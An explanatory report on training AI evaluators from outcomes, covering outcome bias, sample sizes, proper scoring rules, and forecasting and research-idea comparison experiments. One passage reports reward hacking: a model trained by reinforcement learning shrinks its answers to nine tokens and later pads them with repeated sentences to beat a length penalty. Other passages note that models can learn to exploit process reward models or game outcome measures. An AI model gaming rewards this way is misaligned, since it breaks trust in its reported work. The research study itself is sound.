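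Participants might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also tested bets on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If the funder asks people to grade its old decisions, it should therefore hide the results from them.

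Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey note that a result may help a judge infer what the decision-maker knew. Results from many similar decisions also reveal the odds of each outcome, which an outcome-trained evaluator depends on learning. If 1,000 similar patients had the bypass operation, about 80 would die, and a model trained on their records could learn that the risk was about 8% without identifying why any one patient died.

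### How many cases it takes to see past luck

Luck averages out slowly. Suppose the funder wants to know whether projects its evaluator favours succeed 55% of the time, compared with 50% for other projects. A standard formula gives the number of projects needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The term in brackets measures how much the results vary by luck. For 55% against 50%, the formula gives about 1,560 projects per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a difference half as large, 52.5% against 50%, needs about four times as many projects (6,270).

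If the funder split its 400 labelled projects into two groups of 200, it would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the five-point difference. For an 80% chance, the difference would have to be around 14 points. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if projects succeed or fail independently. Projects that all benefit from one event, such as the pandemic, provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

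With few cases, a flexible model can also learn patterns that arose by luck. Suppose four proposals mention a particular microscope and each has a 50% chance of success. There is a 31% chance that at least three will succeed by luck alone. A proposal contains thousands of such details, and some will correlate with success by chance. *Trade-R1* (2026) warns that training on outcomes alone can amplify such spurious correlations when the outcomes come from financial markets, where rewards are delayed and partly random.

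### Rare successes and rare disasters

Luck is harder to average out when most of the value comes from a few cases, as in venture capital, where by VCBench's measure only about 1.9% of young start-ups succeed. Suppose 1% of projects chosen cautiously lead to a breakthrough, compared with 2% of projects chosen boldly. Detecting that difference would take about 2,300 projects per group. With 200 per group, the cautious group would produce at least as many breakthroughs as the bold group a little over a quarter of the time.

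Breakthroughs also differ in value. If one project is worth more than all the others together, the comparison may depend mostly on which group happened to include it. The funder could reduce this noise by using a more common outcome, such as whether a project published anything, but publication would be a worse label because it is further from what the funder wants.

A bad option can look good in the record if its large losses are rare. An option that usually gains 1 unit but has a 1-in-250 chance of losing 500 loses about 1 unit on average, so doing nothing is better. Yet there is a 67% chance that 100 decisions will pass without a large loss. The record then contains 100 gains, and an evaluator trained on it would favour the option. If one large loss has happened, the observed rate is 1 in 100, two and a half times the true risk.

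More data gives only limited help with rare disasters. If 400 decisions pass without a disaster, the funder can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.75%, or 1 in 133, so the risk could still be 1 in 250.

### Judging the reasoning instead

If results are so noisy, the funder could judge the reasoning behind a decision and ignore how it turned out. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for this approach in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay for the AI research organisation Ought, and call it supervising process, as opposed to supervising outcomes. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, without having watched many similar telescopes succeed.

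One of their examples is an AI adviser for business decisions. A developer who supervises outcomes would train it on the returns from past product launches and hires. A developer who supervises process would train it to imitate choices that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, and would give the supervisor AI tools to examine those choices thoroughly. A developer could also combine the two by using a model of long-term results only to choose between options that already look about equally good.

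Stuhlmüller and Byun's two main reasons are that outcome data for long-term decisions is expensive or impossible to collect, and that a capable AI system trained on an outcome measure will eventually have an incentive to game it. The funder could also assess the reasoning in all 1,000 proposals immediately, including whether the pilot data support the main claim and whether the budget covers the work, and these assessments would not depend on luck.

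Some checks on reasoning need no labels. Helzner suggests testing whether a decision-maker's choices change as a stated standard requires when probabilities and consequences change. The funder could edit a proposal to make the team less likely to recruit enough patients, then see whether the evaluator's score falls. An evaluator could pass this test and still be wrong about how likely recruitment problems are, or how much they matter.

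The main objection to relying on process alone is that someone has to know which kinds of reasoning lead to good results, and experts may not. Gong and colleagues noted that individual reviewers of scientific work barely agree with one another. Ought concedes that training directly on results can almost always improve performance on any one metric, and that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way overtook more structured ones.

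Models that judge reasoning have similar weaknesses. Some developers train process reward models, which score each step of an AI system's reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) cautions that these models can be biased or badly calibrated, and that the system in training can learn to exploit them. A trustworthy check of the final answer is harder to exploit, but it doesn't show which steps helped. The paper therefore aims to add feedback on steps while keeping the check on the answer. *Trade-R1* tests reasoning more narrowly, by checking whether it rests on the retrieved evidence and fits the final decision. This can catch invented evidence, but reasoning that cites real evidence can still get the odds wrong.

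Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, also found that making forecasters answer for their outcomes had long-term benefits. They ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, randomly assigned to answer for their process, their outcomes or both, or to a control group. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that having to answer for outcomes makes judgement worse, but most lasted a single session and gave participants little chance to learn. Forecasters get many results to learn from within a few months, whereas the funder waits years for each one.

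The funder can also test its own standards of reasoning. Reviewers would grade the reasoning in the 400 funded proposals without seeing the results, and the funder would then check whether projects with better grades succeeded more often. If half the projects met a criterion such as "the pilot data support the main claim", the funder could reliably detect that the criterion predicts success only if the success rates of the two halves differed by at least about 14 percentage points.

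## Training on predictions that have since been resolved

News questions, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by March, have answers within months, while the funder waits years for a result. Forecasting sites also hold thousands of old questions like this one. News forecasting is therefore a good place to test whether training on outcomes works at all before trying it where outcomes are slow and scarce.

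### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose a model states a probability q that an event will happen. The outcome y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two formulas are in common use as rewards:

log score = y × ln(q) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)

Brier reward = −(q − y)²

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The Brier reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, because training maximizes rewards and a lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecast gets 0 under either formula, and any other forecast gets a negative number.

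Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best score it can expect by stating its true belief. Suppose the true chance of the event is 0.7. The expected log score for stating q is then

0.7 × ln(q) + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 gets an average logarithmic score of −0.61, compared with −0.76 for a forecast of 0.9 and −0.69 for 0.5. For a true chance p and a forecast q, the slope of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal, and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest when the forecast equals the true chance.

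If an event has a true chance p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from luck and is the same for every forecast, and the second is zero only when q equals p. When the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25.

Some sensible-looking rewards don't favor accurate probabilities. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the average penalty for an event with a 70% chance of happening would be 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so a model would learn to claim certainty.

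The two proper scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a model assigns an event a probability of 0.99 and the event doesn't happen, the Brier reward is −0.98, close to its minimum of −1, while the log score is −4.6. The log score has no minimum, so developers who use it usually limit forecasts to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999.

### One training step, and why one is not enough

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues, January 2026) uses the log score as the reward in GRPO, with four answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, without the usual division by the standard deviation. Suppose the four forecasts are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the event happens. The log scores are −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −0.92, and their average is −0.47. The advantages are therefore +0.37, +0.12, −0.04 and −0.44. Training makes the reasoning that led to 0.9 more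 likely and the reasoning that led to 0.4 less likely.

If the true chance was 0.7, this step moved the model in the wrong direction, because 0.9 was overconfident and did best by luck. The table shows what happens to the same four forecasts under each outcome and on average over many similar questions.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average when the true chance is 0.7 | Average if each group's advantages are divided by its standard deviation |
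| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | +0.37 | −1.07 | −0.06 | +0.39 |
| 0.7 | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| 0.6 | −0.04 | +0.32 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 0.4 | −0.44 | +0.72 | −0.09 | −0.73 |

Seven times out of ten, the model moves towards 0.9. In the other three cases, it moves away almost three times as far, so on average 0.7 gains the most and 0.9 loses.

To learn how far to trust, say, a politician's threats, the model needs many questions with similar kinds of evidence, but it doesn't need to see the same question repeatedly. If an event's true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores better than one of 0.9 by 0.15 per question on average, but luck typically shifts that gap by about 0.62. It takes about 65 such questions for the total advantage to be twice the typical effect of luck, and about 1,300 to separate 0.7 from 0.75 in the same way. The funder's 400 labelled projects could therefore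 correct gross overconfidence but not small errors, and only some of them would share any one kind of evidence.

The last column of the table shows the problem with that division, which is part of the original GRPO. The scores are more spread out when the less likely outcome occurs (a standard deviation of 0.66, compared with 0.29), so the division shrinks the large penalties that should discourage overconfidence. In this example, a forecast of 0.9 gains more than the honest forecast as a result.

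Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this happens in practice. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true chance of a "yes", and trained a minimal model that outputs only a probability. With the division, the trained model gave the lowest available probability (1%) in every category with a true chance below one half and the highest (99%) in every category above it. Without the division, its forecasts closely matched the true chances.

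They found the same pattern when a 4-billion-parameter language model learned to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without. (Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened, with forecasts sorted into ten groups by probability.) Both versions had similar accuracy when their forecasts were converted to "yes" or "no", so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

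*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One copy of a small model trained on the answers. A second saw only 100, drawn at random with that chance, or 0 otherwise, much as a forecaster sees only whether an event happened. A third got rewards only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the first copy solved about 75% of the problems and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged 65%, so training on random outcomes usually gave worse results than rewarding format alone. When Levy trained models on real questions with known outcomes, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

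Levy got better results by training on prediction-market prices, which approximate the probability itself. The funder has no such prices for its proposals. In a note from October 2026, Levy says that the outcome-based runs still divided by the standard deviation, which makes their negative results weaker evidence. The experiments were also small, so they show mainly that outcome training can fail with little data and the wrong update rule.

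When a forecast is right by luck, the update also reinforces the whole text that led to it, including any bad argument. Xu (2026) warns in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model reasoning that merely rationalizes what happened.

### The *Future-as-Label* experiment

Turtel and colleagues built their dataset from news articles. For each example, they froze the collection of articles at a cutoff date and generated a yes-or-no question about an event that would resolve later. Qwen3-32B predicted the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash determined the actual outcome. The researchers dropped any question that Gemini couldn't resolve with high confidence.

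This left 5,120 training questions, with prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025. All of them resolved after Qwen's training data ended. The researchers tested the model on two sets of questions with prediction dates from February 2025 onwards. One set had 500 questions generated the same way as the training questions, and the other had 293 that people wrote for Metaculus.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
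| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat an untrained model seven times its size on both sets. Taking the median of seven forecasts from an untrained model barely helped, so the gain from training did not come from averaging out random variation between answers. The gain also carried over to questions people wrote, which suggests the model learned more than the quirks of generated questions.

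The untrained model was a weak forecaster, however. On Metaculus questions, its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and its log score was worse than that baseline's (−0.72 compared with −0.69). Much of what it had to learn was to avoid making wrong predictions with high confidence.

All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting data and models, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The company's sales page, *Custom AI for your business*, lists the method's selection as a workshop spotlight alongside customer testimonials. The authors have published the training data and model weights, so others can check the work.

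*Curating the Future* reports that training a model directly on questions generated from daily news made its forecasts worse, but that the same approach improved them once the researchers selected the questions carefully.

### Random labels as a control

Training on news questions might improve a model's forecasts for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, such as reading a lot of recent news or practising the answer format. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) tested for this with a control group.

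Two models, each with 14 billion parameters, wrote two forecasts with reasoning for each of about 9,400 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models were then trained to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome, using Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Control models trained on the same pairs, but with the preferred forecast chosen at random. The table gives Brier scores on 2,300 later questions.

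| Model | Untrained | Trained on random labels | Trained on real outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

All of DeepSeek-R1's improvement came from the outcomes, but about a third of Phi-4's also appeared when it was trained on random labels. The researchers suspect that Phi-4 learned more from the news articles because its original training data ended earlier. A funder could run the same control cheaply by shuffling the success labels in its file and training a second evaluator on them. If the second evaluator did just as well, the first would have learned nothing from the outcomes.

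A drawback of ranking pairs is that it records which forecast was closer but not by how much. If the true chance is 0.7, the higher of two forecasts wins 70% of the time, so a forecast of 0.95 usually beats the correct forecast of 0.7. Consistent with this concern, DeepSeek-R1 made more very good forecasts after training (33% had a Brier score below 0.05, up from 23%) but also slightly more very bad ones (8.5% scored above 0.5, up from 7.5%).

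In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues switched to the Brier score itself as the reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in larger runs, on another 100,000 generated ones. They used each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led the model to memorize outcomes.

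Standard GRPO made the model overconfident, as Bereket and Leskovec describe. The model put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it described this as extremely unlikely and then gave a probability of zero. Removing the division by the standard deviation cut the share of extreme forecasts to 8%, but some answers drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers reduced both problems by adding penalties for nonsense, foreign-language passages and missing explanations.

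The best system was trained with ReMax, a related method that subtracts a baseline from each reward instead of dividing by the spread, and combined the forecasts of seven runs. On 1,265 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. Training on outcomes had made a small model more accurate than a leading model of the time, but still much less accurate than people betting their own money.

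### Better probabilities or better ranking?

A model can lower its Brier score without getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If most questions in the training data resolve "no", it can learn to give lower probabilities. This doesn't help the funder rank proposals, because lowering every forecast by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions, with five proper scoring rules as the reward, and tested it on 965 others. Of the test events, 28.5% happened, so a forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204.

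| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Chance of ranking correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |

The last column shows the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, which would be 50% for random guesses. Training cut the calibration error by about half or more but raised this chance by less than three percentage points, so most of the visible gain came from more realistic probabilities. More realistic probabilities help a funder decide whether any of the remaining proposals is worth the money, but they do little to help it choose between two.

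The other three scoring rules gave Brier scores from 0.168 to 0.173. All five rules make honesty optimal in theory, but they weight errors differently, so limited training produces somewhat different models. Most of the comparison uses one training run per rule, so the small difference between the log and Brier rewards is a weak reason to prefer either.

### Training models to gather their own evidence

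In the experiments above, the model made its forecast from evidence that someone else had collected. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic notes that the most successful tournament systems so far have combined an off-the-shelf language model with research tailored to forecasting. Several groups have since trained models to do the research as well.

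Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had a model search an archive of dated news articles and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. This let them score several forecasts against one outcome, so 1,028 events yielded 3,965 training tasks. Training reduced the Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626, or to 0.668 when it used only one date per event. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The funder could similarly ask for a forecast at the time of application and another after each annual report, although luck in a project's outcome would still affect the scores of all its forecasts.

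Ye and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from finding better articles. They took the articles found by the trained and untrained models and gave them to several models that could not search. These models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from judging evidence better, which is encouraging for an evaluator that reads a fixed proposal file.

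*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on questions whose answers nobody knew yet, which rules out leakage of the outcome. Each evening, the system collected 500 questions from 72 websites, such as what the next day's highest temperature in Dallas would be. The model searched the web and stated its probabilities. The following evening, the system looked up the answers, calculated Brier rewards for the stored forecasts and used them to update the model.

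After eight days of this, three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) were generally more accurate and better calibrated on a common set of 500 questions than at the start. They could read prediction-market prices during their searches, so they may partly have learned to find and copy other people's estimates. Over five days of observation, the system discarded an average of 36% of questions because no answer could be retrieved by the following evening. The loop works because most answers arrive within a day, whereas the funder would have to store its forecasts for years before the first update.

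In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. They withheld market prices and let the model search the web through filters meant to remove later information. They report that it outperformed every leading model they tested on 265 test questions, with a Brier score of 0.254 compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5.

That lead is too small to rank the two models. Individual Brier scores in such tests typically have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so an average over 265 questions has a standard error of about 0.012, six times the difference. Comparing the models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, but even if it halved the standard error, that would still be three times the difference. Both models did slightly worse than always answering 50%, while the market's prices scored 0.189. The questions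 were hard by design, since Afifi and colleagues kept only those where the market price was between 10% and 90%.

Training lowered the Qwen model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast from 79% to nearly 100%. The trained model also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. When Afifi and colleagues let the models see the market price, all of their forecasts moved close to it and none reliably beat it.

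### From forecasting events to evaluating decisions

The questions in these experiments are about whether something will happen, such as whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire by a certain date. A good answer takes into account everything the people involved might do and how likely they are to do it. Such a forecast is useful to an onlooker, but a negotiator needs to know how likely a ceasefire is if they offer a particular concession and if they don't.

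The funder has the same problem. Suppose it asks a well-trained forecaster whether each of two projects will succeed, and neither can succeed without funding. The committee is 90% likely to fund the first, which would then have a 50% chance of success. It is 30% likely to fund the second, which would then have an 80% chance. The correct forecasts are therefore 45% and 24%. The forecaster ranks the first project higher because it correctly predicts what the committee will do, although the second is the better one to fund.

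To evaluate the decision, the model has to forecast both the chance of success if the funder accepts the proposal and the chance if it declines. Interpreting the difference between these forecasts as the effect of the money requires further assumptions. Scoring the forecasts is also harder, because there is no outcome to compare with the forecast for the option the funder didn't take.

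## Training on pairs of past research ideas

Some records include the results of both options. Researchers who publish a new AI method usually compare it with several older ones on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. An evaluator can read descriptions of two of these methods and predict which scored higher, and the paper's results supply the label. A funder makes a similar choice when it can fund only one of two proposals.

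### Why comparing two options is easier than scoring one

Labeling a single idea requires a standard of success. Forty citations might be a lot for a paper in pure mathematics but few for one in machine learning. Without such a standard, researchers often rely on opinion. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), for example, collected 1,099 research proposals for the SoundnessBench benchmark and labeled them using reviewers' assessments.

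Comparing two well-matched options requires no absolute standard. When two papers come from the same field and month, anything that raises citations across the field helps both. Matching by field would also stop the funder's adoption label from penalizing work in small fields. But an evaluator trained only on such pairs never learns to compare a microscopy project with one on remote diagnosis, which the funder has to do. The label on a pair also doesn't show whether the better proposal is worth funding.

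Models also seem to do better with direct comparison. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a test in which language models saw the first fifth of two training runs and predicted which would end better. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 72% of 69 pairs when asked about both runs together, and on 54% when the researchers compared its separate forecasts for each run. Claude Opus 5 was right on 94% of 39 pairs when asked about both runs together, and on 62% with separate forecasts. The advantage did not appear in every condition.

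Pairing projects does not create new evidence. If ten projects in a field succeeded and ten failed, a funder can form 100 pairs of a success and a failure, but it still has only 20 outcomes. A project that succeeded by luck would appear in ten of the pairs.

### Counting an answer only if it survives a swap

When language models choose between two texts, they often favour one position, such as the first. Researchers therefore ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count the answer as correct only if the model picks the right text both times. Three ways of answering without any knowledge show how this rule changes what a score means.

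| Way of answering | Accuracy in a single order | Score under the swap rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always pick the first option | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Pick the title that comes first alphabetically | 50% | 50% |

A model can therefore score below 50% and still predict better than chance. Suppose it picks the right option in both orders on 45% of pairs, picks the wrong one in both orders on 15%, and changes its answer with the order on the remaining 40%. It scores 45%, but it would average 65% if each pair were shown in only one order, because it is right in one of the two orders whenever its answer changes.

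The rule can also exaggerate how much a model learned about the subject. Tong and colleagues used it to score their judge of scientific papers, and training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 5.3% to 61.9%. A score of 5.3% almost certainly means that the untrained model gave contradictory answers on most pairs, so much of the gain must have come from learning to answer consistently.

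### Methods compared in the same paper

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected ideas and results from papers at major AI conferences. They paired only methods from the same paper, because different papers often use different settings. They required at least three benchmarks for each pair and labeled the method that won on most of them as better.

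Authors tend to describe their own method at length but write only a sentence or two about the baselines, the older methods they compare it with. Wen and colleagues therefore had a language model summarize each baseline from the paper that first proposed it, and told the model to leave out all results.

The training set had 6,000 pairs and the test set had 1,585. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers over four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common mistake was treating higher scores as better on measures where lower is better.

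The finished system searches for related papers from before June 2024, summarizes them and then asks a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the 6,000 labels to name the winner. It was right on 77.0% of the test pairs, compared with 51.9% for the original GPT-4.1 using the same search. Other leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did about as well as the original GPT-4.1. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, which is too harsh because random guessing scores 25% under the swap rule.

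Background knowledge also seems to matter. The same training raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo, whose data ended in September 2021, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Search summaries of whole papers raised the untrained GPT-4.1's accuracy on 600 pairs from 42.0% to 53.0%. Abstracts alone lowered it to 38.8% because they biased the model towards older ideas.

For a human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority vote of each topic's five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best experts on each topic were right on 27 (60.0%), but this overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues chose them by their results on these same pairs.

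With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is wide:

64.4% ± 1.96 × √(0.644 × 0.356 / 45) = 64.4% ± 14.0%

The system's true accuracy on pairs like these could therefore be from about 50% to 78%. The same calculation gives 34% to 64% for the experts' vote, so the ranges overlap. The system is probably better than these experts, but seven extra correct answers are too few to show by how much. Its 77.0% accuracy on the full test set has a much narrower range, about 75% to 79%, but the experts judged only 45 of those pairs.

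Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial features. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not noticeably mislead it, and it favoured longer descriptions only slightly. They then gave a language model samples of the system's choices and asked it to suggest features that the preferred ideas shared, such as more advanced mathematics. For each of the 289 suggested features, they compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature with its accuracy on the other pairs. The averages were 81.3% and 68.5%, respectively. The system does rely on such features, especially on how complex or specialized an idea is, but they can't account for most of its accuracy.

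### Methods ranked on public leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan wanted to use smaller models and have them explain their choices. They took results from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked published methods by their scores on each benchmark. They built 11,488 pairs, each comparing two methods on a single benchmark, and used 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of all the scores listed for that benchmark, which excludes the pairs with the closest scores.

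They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in several ways. One version learned to output only the winner. Others wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for naming the right winner. Some of these were first trained on 170 pairs with explanations taken from published papers. The table gives accuracy under the swap rule. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

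| Model | Own test set (869 pairs) | Other fields, 2024 onwards (705 pairs) | Pairs from Wen and colleagues (1,750) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Trained on bare labels | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (DAPO) | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Explanations, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Explanations, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
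| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

Every trained model in the table beat GPT-5 by at least ten points on Mule and colleagues' own test set. Mule and colleagues did not split this set by date, so the training data contains ideas from the same years as the test, and Qwen3 may have already seen the leaderboards. They argue that it is unlikely to be recalling the results, since the untrained model did so badly.

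The advantage nearly disappeared on newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. In 52 of these pairs, every paper dated from 2025 or later. The best trained model was right on 30 of the 52 and GPT-5 on 25, but 52 pairs are too few to show which model is better. A funder can expect a similar drop when new projects differ from those in its file of past decisions.

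Reinforcement learning alone also led to reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, with up to 1 more point for using the right format. After about 23,000 training steps, the responses became very long and the reward fell sharply. Then the responses shrank to nine tokens, enough for only the required format and the answer, and the reward recovered. When Mule and colleagues penalized responses shorter than 600 characters, the model still predicted well but filled the space by repeating three or four sentences instead of explaining its predictions.

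Training the model on the explanations first kept its reasoning from shrinking during training with DAPO. With Dr. GRPO, the reasoning still shrank, often to superficial claims, such as one idea being "more recent", though the descriptions gave no dates.

### Papers compared by citations

Tong and colleagues used far more data. They trained their citation judge, Scientific Judge, on 720,341 paper pairs, 83% of them from physics. Its only inputs are the two papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates. In each training pair, the gap is at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. Test pairs had to differ by more, at least 32 citations and 50%, so the main test measures performance on clear cases.

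The judge received a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not cause overconfidence, because the judge only names a winner, and its best choice is always the idea more likely to win. However, the judge gives no probability, so a near tie looks the same as an obvious win.

The table shows how training changed the accuracy of the version with 30 billion parameters.

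| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4, a leading model of early 2026, scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The gap between it and the trained model was 11 pairs in 1,000, well within the margin of error, so the trained model matched GPT-5.4 but did not clearly beat it. GPT-5.4 was better on computer science (87.5% to 83.5%), and the trained model was better on mathematics and physics.

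On 194 pairs of papers published between September and December 2025, after the base model's release, training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, so the gain does not come from memory of those papers. Part of what the judge learned also carries over between fields. Training only on computer science raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics.

### Training with reasoning or with bare labels

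A funder would like an evaluator that explains its choices, but training models to imitate written reasoning worked badly. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reason through each training pair several times, kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer, and trained the model on it. The model's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.0%, whereas training on the labels alone raised it to 77.0%. They suspect the reasoning was poor because GPT-4.1 was close to guessing, in which case many of the answers kept were right only by luck.

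Training on better reasoning helped only a little. Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-5's reasoning for 1,369 pairs that GPT-5 had judged correctly, and the model scored 25.5%, about the same as before. Training on explanations from published papers raised the score to 37.5%. Both training sets were much smaller than the set of bare labels, so comparing these scores with the bare-label result is not quite fair. Reinforcement learning then brought the two versions to 68.9% and 71.4%, still below the 77.1% from bare labels.

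The model trained on bare labels lost this lead on the pairs from Wen and colleagues. Two of the models trained by reinforcement learning did better there, but one had stopped reasoning and the other's reasoning had become superficial. The model with coherent explanations did slightly worse than the one trained on bare labels. The better transfer therefore seems to come from training on rewards, and the explanations may have little to do with it.

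Tong and colleagues trained all their judges to reason before answering and did not test training on bare labels, so their results don't show how the two approaches compare. The funder could reasonably train on bare labels first. If it also needs reasons to give applicants, it should not assume that a model's written explanation is the real basis for its choice.

### Ideas that never became papers

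Because of publication bias, published papers over-represent ideas that worked. Suppose researchers try 100 new ideas against a standard method, and 20 do better. They publish 18 of the successes and 2 of the failures. The new idea wins in 90% of the published comparisons but only 20% of all comparisons, so an evaluator that learned to favour new ideas would do very well when tested on published papers and badly in use. Even the losing methods in published papers are mostly former successes, since researchers choose well-known methods as baselines. Training data drawn from papers therefore contains few ideas that failed outright, though a funder has to recognize many of these.

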